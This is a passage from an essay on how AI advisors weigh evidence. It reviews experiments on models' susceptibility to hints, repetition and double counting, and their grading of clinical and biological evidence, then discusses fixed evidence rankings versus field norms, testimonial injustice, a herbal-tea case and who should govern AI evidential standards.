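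*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models followed endorsements more as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and that wrong endorsements from highly qualified people made models more confident in their mistakes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as susceptible as other models. Models were easier to mislead in mathematics than in medicine, even though mathematical answers are easier to check.

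In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested much weaker sources. They sampled up to 500 answers from small models to each multiple-choice question, with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". In two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least 7 on average.

The right size of the shift is easy to calculate when the prompt states how accurate a source is. On a question with four options, suppose the source names the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The likelihood ratio for the answer it names is

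*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

This ratio equals 1 when *r* is 25%, so a source that does no better than chance should have no influence. A ratio of 7 corresponds to an accuracy of 70%, which is probably too high for a dog. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the ratio by 361, but it multiplied it by only about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models still moved towards an answer when its source had a stated accuracy of 0%, and when the source was described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

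The models could respond correctly to a plain statement that an answer was wrong, so they did not simply favour any option the prompt mentioned. Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for following hints. They produced a similar pattern by training a tiny model this way, but that doesn't show that Qwen or Gemma learned it the same way. Their method needs so many samples that they tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger and may behave differently.

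### When repetition counts as evidence

Schuster and colleagues measured how repetition affects the models' ranking of sources. They paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways.

| Social media claim | Average shift towards it | Which source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
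| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |

The models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it. The number of people should have mattered more, since only a second user could add independent evidence. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

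Training the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer to a repeated table as it had given to a single one worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between government and unnamed sources, and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for government sources. The training examples were simple tables, so the method may work less well on web pages that repeat a claim in different words.

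Teaching models to always count several reports from the same source as one would be a mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested that rule in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems with an exact answer. Two sources each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how strongly reports from the same source share errors.

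Suppose the odds start even and all six reports say yes. If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 65/35, and the probability rises to 98%. If each source has repeated one report three times, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the probability is 78%. Counting each source once gives 78% in both cases, which is right for copies but much too low for independent reports.

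When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 problems where the reports' errors were independent. Their answers had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but were typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also became less accurate on independent reports but improved on copied ones. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems, yet its answers became slightly more accurate.

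The leading models can therefore weigh dependent reports very well when they know the numbers. But an AI advisor that finds a dozen web pages has to work out which ones share a source, and the experiment did not test that.

### Grading clinical claims

In medicine, researchers can compare a model's judgement of evidence with published grades. For *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade that could be converted to a four-level scale like GRADE's, from high to very low. The study tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical models.

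The study compared the grade each model stated with a grade read from the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these numbers at the end of each claim, trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from them, and tested it on claims not used in training.

The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a given grade, this is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen claim with that grade higher than a randomly chosen claim with a different grade. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. Averaged over the four grades, the median model scored 71.8, so its internal activity contained some information about the grade.

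The models' stated grades contained almost no information about the correct grade. Without examples to follow, the median model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four grades. The classifier was right 47% of the time. The comparison excludes six models that could not give usable grades.

The gap in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 49% of the test claims were graded "low". Always answering "low" would have beaten the classifier. The classifier could learn from its training data that "low" was common, while the models had no way to know this. A fairer comparison is how well each set of grades ranked the claims from weak to strong. On this measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the classifier scored 0.34 and the stated grades scored −0.03.

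The information in the models' internal activity was mostly about wording. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words in each claim, without using a language model, scored 78.9, higher than any of the 22 models. Adding the models' internal activity to the word counts never helped. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52, close to guessing. The smallest of the 22 models also scored highest among them, which would be surprising if the classifier were detecting medical understanding.

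The grades are a questionable standard. About 96% of them come from a database of individual randomized trials, which the study sorted automatically by risk of bias. The best trials got "moderate", although GRADE would start them at "high". The model saw only a sentence about the finding, and even an expert could rarely judge from one sentence how well a trial was run. Most of the claims graded "high" describe practices that later trials overturned, and they kept the grade they had before the reversal, so a model that knew about the later trial and answered "very low" would have lost a mark.

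The study therefore gives good reason not to ask these models to grade the evidence for a claim from the claim alone. It is much less informative about whether a model could grade the evidence after reading the trials, as products such as EvidenceGrade are designed to do.

### Real evidence with known answers

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when given stronger evidence, from a more authoritative source or a controlled experiment, but their accuracy did not always improve. To tell whether a model's confidence has changed by the right amount, researchers need to test it with real evidence on questions whose answers they already know.

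Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built such a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses. One kind is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each it gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment the model does not see.

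Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 75 and 74, but their probabilities were much less useful. The researchers scored these by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, where lower is better, and neither model did significantly better than that. This may be partly because the researchers made half the hypotheses true, and the models generally gave probabilities that were too low. Telling them to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

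The researchers also measured how far each new result moved the models' estimates, using decibans, Turing's unit for the weight of evidence. Both models moved further than the outcomes justified, so a wrong starting point can't explain all of their errors. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and too much to broad summaries of activity across all genes, which biologists considered only indirectly relevant.

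Igoe and colleagues then trained an open-weight model on hypotheses with known outcomes. The best version reached an AUROC of 82 and an average squared error of 0.18. But when they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, only part of the improvement carried over. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it had not learned which evidence mattered in the new area.

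## One ranking for every field, or each field's own rules

The biology results of Igoe and colleagues suggest that some skill in weighing evidence carries over between subjects, while some has to come from the subject itself. Designers of AI advisors face the same division when they choose between a fixed ranking of evidence for every subject and the norms of each field or community.

### The case for a fixed ranking

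A fixed ranking makes an advisor consistent. If the advisor tells one person that a few case reports can't show that a supplement works, it should not accept equally thin evidence when someone else asks about a different supplement. A published ranking is also easy to check. Bâra and Oprea printed the weights that SCEPTER gives to each type of study, so any reader can recompute a score, or notice that an unclassified document can outscore an expert's opinion. Finding a similar flaw in an advisor that judges every case on its merits would take a large experiment.

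Perhaps the best argument for a fixed ranking is that it stops people from choosing whichever standard gives the answer they want. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives evidence that language models also switch between standards. In an exploratory audit, an automated auditor showed a model a short policy argument and asked it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The auditor then attributed the same text to various politicians and think tanks. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rating every time and explained that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it. In another, its ratings varied by 0.40, and it called this a good reminder to consider the source.

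A preregistered follow-up collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator, with each request made separately. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for two arguments about American AI policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war group, and College Republicans is a conservative student group.

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
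| Based on national security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The gap depended on what the group was arguing, so it can't be explained simply by Sol trusting one group more. Some of the models' written assessments included doubts that the named group would take such a position, and Loi thinks these doubts lowered the argument's score. The study used only six texts and never showed them without a name, so it can't show whether the names lowered one group's scores or raised the other's. Still, a published rule about when names should count would make such shifts much easier to challenge.

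Whoever writes a fixed ranking can still be tempted to choose a standard that suits them. A drug company would benefit from a ranking that put trials first, since it can afford to run them, and a government would benefit from one that put official statements first.

### Where fields differ

Researchers and practitioners in different fields ask different questions and have access to different evidence. A doctor usually wants to know a treatment's average effect, while a historian may want to know what happened on one occasion. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but a hierarchy with randomized trials at the top would rank their evidence low because they can't run such trials on planets.

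Mistakes also do more harm in some fields than in others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this makes value judgements part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

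A little algebra shows how large the difference can be. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *L* the harm from accepting it if it is false, and *G* the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*L*, and rejecting it has an expected harm of *pG*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If selling a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer should be more than 99.9% sure the batch is safe before selling it. If selling bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, 75% is enough.

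The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by saying that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. That answer is not very convincing, since people can use a rough estimate without treating it as established. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by looking at the form in which they must communicate their results.

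That defence seems to apply to AI advisors too. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a usable answer, and an advisor that replies "probably" must have a threshold for using the word. If it gives a percentage instead, users can apply their own threshold, but many would find that harder.

Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions to see whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, caused cancer, and their tumour counts differed. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who worries more about missing a poison may reasonably classify more of them as cancer.

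Inductive risk supports domain norms less than it may seem to. The harm a mistake could do affects how sure someone should be before they act, but usually not how much a study should change their belief. A developer could therefore keep one ranking for all subjects and require stronger evidence about drugs than about buckles. Douglas's example is different, because the pathologists' concerns could influence the data themselves. A better reason for domain norms is that fields differ in what evidence they can get. If an advisor gives too little weight to the best evidence a field can get, changing how sure it must be before acting won't correct that error.

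### Astrology has norms too

An advisor that deferred to each field would have to defer to astrologers about astrology, since they too have textbooks, training courses and established methods for reading a birth chart. Fields also overlap. Virologists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts have all studied the origin of COVID-19, so telling an advisor to follow the field's rules would not settle which field's rules to follow.

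Someone might reply that astrology is justified by its own standards, just as medicine is by its own, and that neither set of standards is better. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, breaks this view into three claims: there are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies; judgements about justification can be true only relative to a system of standards; and there are many such systems, none more correct than the others.

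Boghossian argues that relativists can't explain how they accept any standards of their own. A standard seems to be a general claim, such as "careful observation justifies beliefs about the planets." Accepting it means believing it is true, but relativists deny that any such claim is simply true. The philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested that they could treat standards as instructions rather than claims, which people follow because they expect them to produce reliable beliefs. Boghossian replied that anyone who follows an instruction for that reason must think a conflicting instruction is less reliable, and so can't also think the conflicting one is just as correct.

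Philosophers often test these ideas on the dispute between Galileo, who relied on his telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who is often said to have treated the Bible as better evidence about the heavens. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, argue that Boghossian's approach distorts the sense in which the two sides were on a par. Boghossian (2006), in *The Paradox Resolved*, concedes that people who have good reason to doubt their own standards may sometimes be unable to tell which standards are correct, but argues that it does not follow that they never can.

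An AI advisor can assess astrology without settling this debate. A user who asks whether next month is a good time to have an operation wants a prediction, and people can check predictions against what happens. In 1985, the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test in *Nature* in which astrologers received a person's birth chart and had to pick that person's personality profile out of three. They were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

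Goldman explains how a novice can use such results without becoming an expert. Few people can predict an eclipse over their town, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, especially when there were many possible answers, probably knows something others don't, and the people they train may well know it too. Goldman suggests track records may be a novice's best evidence. Credentials are less helpful for comparing whole fields because they mainly show approval from within a field, and astrologers can approve of each other.

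A debate can also help, even if the novice can't follow the details. Goldman thinks it is some evidence that one expert knows more if she answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, though he warns that a smooth performance can mislead. A language model can write a confident reply to any objection, so when the arguments come from other models, an AI advisor should probably give little weight to whether every objection got an answer.

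Novices often can't get track records, as Goldman acknowledges, and some questions never get a clear answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements when experts disagree. An AI advisor should have an advantage, since it can search for old predictions and compare them with what happened. But having the information may not be enough, because in the experiments with the reference binder, several models correctly identified the observer with the better record and then ignored that record when choosing an answer.

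### Fixing the principles and estimating the rest

A middle position is to apply a few general principles to all subjects but estimate how reliable each kind of evidence is in each subject. The principles would include considering how often a source has been right about similar questions, whether several reports rest on separate observations, and whether the evidence is relevant to the user's situation.

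Under this approach, the same kind of evidence can have very different weights. If someone always gets a rash an hour after eating nuts, their experience is good evidence that the nuts are responsible. The same person might say that a diet has kept them free of cancer for ten years. Suppose 97% of people stay free of cancer for ten years if the diet works, and 95% do if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, so the report is very weak evidence that the diet works. A fixed ranking would put both reports at the bottom because both are personal experience.

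Loi proposes a detailed version of the middle position. Loi wants developers to write an "epistemic constitution", a public set of norms for how AI systems weigh evidence and express confidence, which others can challenge and revise. A "Platonic" constitution would set standards of correct reasoning in advance and by default ignore who is making an argument. Loi contrasts this with a "Liberal" constitution, which would set procedures for inquiry and let a system consider the source when it has a good reason.

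Loi prefers the Liberal version because a system can check some claims itself but must take others on trust. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, but a hospital's statement about its own infection rate is testimony, so it matters whether the hospital had a motive to understate the rate. Many arguments contain both kinds of claim. If a think tank builds a valid argument on figures from its own survey, the system should judge the logic without regard to the think tank, consider the source when judging the figures, and show the user how it treated each part.

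Loi's constitution has eight principles:

| Principle | What the AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its stated reasons, evidence and judgements about sources available for others to examine |
| Crediting costly signals | Give more weight to a statement that costs the speaker something, if the cost is a reason to trust it |
| Responding to challenges | Answer objections with reasons |
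| Revisability | Change its approach for good reasons, but not because of pressure alone |
| Calibration | Avoid both overstating certainty and hedging too much |
| Provenance | Distinguish what it got from training, inference, the conversation and outside searches |
| Fair representation | Describe disagreements without distorting or omitting positions |
| Resistance to gaming | Reach the same judgement however someone frames the question |

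Statements against the speaker's own interest show why a simple rule about sources could go wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tobacco executive would admit a product is dangerous if it is, and a 1% chance if it isn't. A real admission has a likelihood ratio of 20. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone would invent the quotation, whether or not the product is dangerous. The chance of coming across the quotation is now 28% if the product is dangerous and about 11% if it isn't, so the ratio drops to about 2.6. Loi therefore wants systems to assess separately whether the attribution is plausible, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. A fake quotation doesn't make the argument bad, but there is no longer a reason to give the argument extra credit.

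A defender of the Platonic approach could try to write all this into the rules. Loi responds that the costs of speaking out vary too much between people and institutions to list in advance. This is plausible, but accepting it means giving up some of the benefits of a fixed ranking. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same principles and reach different conclusions, and leaves the task of turning the principles into standards an auditor could apply to future work.

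Loi's test for a good norm, which adapts an idea from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also has a problem. A norm passes if nobody who wants to sustain a cooperative, self-correcting search for the truth could reasonably reject it. In the dispute over vaccines and autism, each side accuses the other of not wanting that. Someone would have to decide whose objections count as reasonable before the test could help.

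The middle position also leaves open how broadly to define a subject. Doctors' record with antibiotics may be a poor guide to their record with back pain, but if an advisor divides medicine too finely, it will have hardly any past cases to learn from. The principles can also conflict. RALES was a very reliable trial, but it did not quite fit the woman of 80 with weak kidneys. A specialist's opinion might fit her better but be less reliable. No general principle determines how much relevance should make up for a given loss of reliability.

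### Due credit is not equal credit

Estimates of reliability can be unfair to people as well as inaccurate. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Ripley of murdering her boyfriend, whose father tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker (2007) uses this scene in *Testimonial Injustice* to introduce her idea that people can be wronged as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. In her example from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of beating and raping a white girl, even though the evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled.

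People can also get too little credit through an innocent mistake. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks a man up online, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and so discounts what he says about ethics. The man deserved more credit, but the philosopher did him no injustice because her mistake didn't come from prejudice.

Fricker says that a hearer should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. By that standard, an AI advisor need not treat all kinds of knowledge as equal, because the credit due can vary between speakers, and between subjects for the same speaker. The bowhead hunters deserved a lot of credit about whales under the ice, but much less about which whales were a separate species.

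Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that giving people the credit the evidence supports is not enough. She imagines male scientists who correctly judge their female colleagues to be reliable, but who think even more highly of themselves for no good reason. They give the women exactly the credit they are due, yet never accept what the women tell them. It might never occur to other scientists to ask whether the women are reliable. An AI advisor could fail in similar ways if it rated a patient's account as credible but always preferred what it had learned in training, or if it never searched for patients' accounts.

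Lackey also argues that giving someone too much credit can insult them. Someone who assumes that a Black man is an expert on drugs because he is Black wrongs him as a knower. An advisor would make a related mistake if it assumed that an Indigenous user must be an expert on medicinal plants.

By Fricker's definition, a fixed ranking that puts experience below trials is not a testimonial injustice if it applies to everyone and does not rest on prejudice. It can still produce unfair results, because companies have little reason to pay for trials of a plant they can't patent, and people who rely on such plants will often have only experience to offer. That is a good reason to fund more trials, but it does not make the existing evidence stronger.

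### A question about a herb

Suppose a user takes medicine for high blood pressure and asks an AI advisor whether to drink a herbal tea that their community has used for generations to "calm the blood". No trial has tested the herb. A study found that it lowered blood pressure in rats, and doctors have published one report of a patient who fainted after combining it with blood pressure medicine. The national health agency has published nothing about it.

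| Policy | What the advisor would tell the user |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking with trials at the top | No trials show that this herb lowers blood pressure, so I can't recommend it. |
| Official sources only | The health agency does not list this herb as a treatment. Please follow its advice on high blood pressure. |
| Medicine's norms | Nobody knows whether this herb works in people. One patient fainted after combining it with medicine like yours, so speak to your doctor before trying it. |
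| The community's norms | People in your community use this tea to calm the blood. An experienced healer can show you how to prepare it and how much to drink. |
| Equal credit for all sources | Your community finds the tea helpful, but doctors are unsure. Both views deserve respect, and the choice is yours. |
| General principles, with reliability estimated by subject | Your community's experience is a good reason to think that the tea alone rarely makes people ill straight away. It can't show whether the tea prevents strokes or is safe with your medicine. Keep taking the medicine, and ask a pharmacist about the combination before you drink the tea. |

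Most of these answers contain nothing false, but several leave out what the user most needs to know. The fixed ranking is right about whether the herb works, but it could lead an advisor to ignore the case report because of its low rank. One case report is weak evidence that the tea causes fainting, but fainting can be dangerous and asking a pharmacist takes little effort, so by Rudner's reasoning even weak evidence is enough to justify asking. Giving all sources equal credit leaves the user to deal with the risk alone, even though it sounds respectful.

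The community is better placed to notice some effects than others. If a healer has given the tea to 300 people and would have heard about any serious reaction within a day, but has heard of none, the true rate of such reactions is probably below 1%. This is useful evidence that neither the trials nor the health agency can provide. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people can't feel whether the tea is lowering it.

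Strokes are even harder to learn about from experience. Suppose 10 in 100 people with untreated high blood pressure would have a stroke within ten years, and the tea prevented a fifth of those strokes. A healer who followed 100 tea drinkers for a decade would see about 8 strokes instead of 10, and could not tell whether the difference was luck. The tradition may also be older than the user's medicine, in which case earlier generations could not have learned anything about combining the two.

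The answer should depend on the user's purpose. Someone who wants to stop their medicine and rely on the tea needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to drink it at family gatherings, because a mistake could lead to a stroke. If the pharmacist approves the combination, the user could also measure their blood pressure at home for several weeks before and after starting the tea. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so this would be only a rough test, but it would give feedback that the community has historically lacked.

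### Who should decide

Developers, states, professions, affected communities and users could each claim the right to choose among these policies. The table compares them.

| Who decides | Competence | Accountability | Openness to correction | Risk of one standard reaching everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know how their models behave, but are not experts in most fields | Mainly to customers, investors and courts | Can fix mistakes quickly, but may not reveal them | High, because one change can reach all their users |
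| States | Can collect data and hire experts, but may interfere with them | To courts, and in democracies to voters | Often slow, especially if a minister is responsible for the mistake | High within a country |
| Professions | High on their own subjects | To regulators and their own members | Publish criticism, but may share a bias | Moderate, since professions and countries differ |
| Affected communities | Know their own experience, practices and priorities | To their members, although leaders may not represent them all | Varies | Low, unless others apply their rules more widely |
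| Users | Know their own circumstances and values, but often not the evidence | Bear many of the consequences themselves | Can change their minds at once, but may not notice a mistake | Low |

Developers already make most of these decisions because they build the systems. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems will increasingly produce and organise knowledge as well as retrieve it. They warn that badly designed systems could weaken people's thinking skills and cause "epistemic drift". They want systems to be demonstrably competent, open to falsification and intellectually virtuous, and to keep technical records of where information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. They all work at Google, which has an interest in developers keeping a central role, but their proposal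 also calls for new social institutions.

The case for letting each profession set its own rules is that its members already have ways to challenge each other's judgements. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026), which is about education, points out that disciplines establish what counts as knowledge through peer review and collective deliberation, and that members can reopen a question later. When many schools adopt an AI system, the way it organises a subject begins to shape what teachers do, though it may not have gone through that process. But letting professions set their own rules would give astrologers authority over astrology unless someone outside the profession could check their record.

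States can break this kind of deadlock, but a government that controls an advisor's sources can spread its own mistakes directly, as America.gov could on vaccines. Communities have a strong claim to decide how others use their knowledge and which outcomes matter to them, but a weaker claim to decide what is true about a drug interaction. Their members may also disagree. Public consultation can't settle factual questions either, such as whether a herb prevents strokes.

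Letting users decide everything respects their independence but removes a useful check. Loi draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are naturally good at defending their own views and that this works well when others challenge them. An advisor that adopted each user's preferred standard would rarely challenge that user. Someone who trusted only traditional medicine, for example, would hear only about evidence that traditional healers accept.

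Having several standards also makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose five AI advisors each have a 10% chance of getting a question wrong. All five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 questions if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they follow the same standard and make the same errors. Users are misled equally often either way, but when errors are independent, a misled user who asks a second advisor will usually get a different answer. Different companies' models are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent even without a shared standard.

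This is a reason not to let a single body set all the weights, but it doesn't mean every group needs a say on every question. Professions could propose how to assess evidence in their fields, as long as outsiders can test their track records. Communities could control access to their own knowledge and describe how they came by it. Users could say which outcomes they care about and how much risk they would accept. States could require developers to publish their rules about evidence and to let independent researchers test whether models follow them. Developers would have to justify their choices when these groups disagree, for example when a healer and a pharmacist give different advice about the tea.
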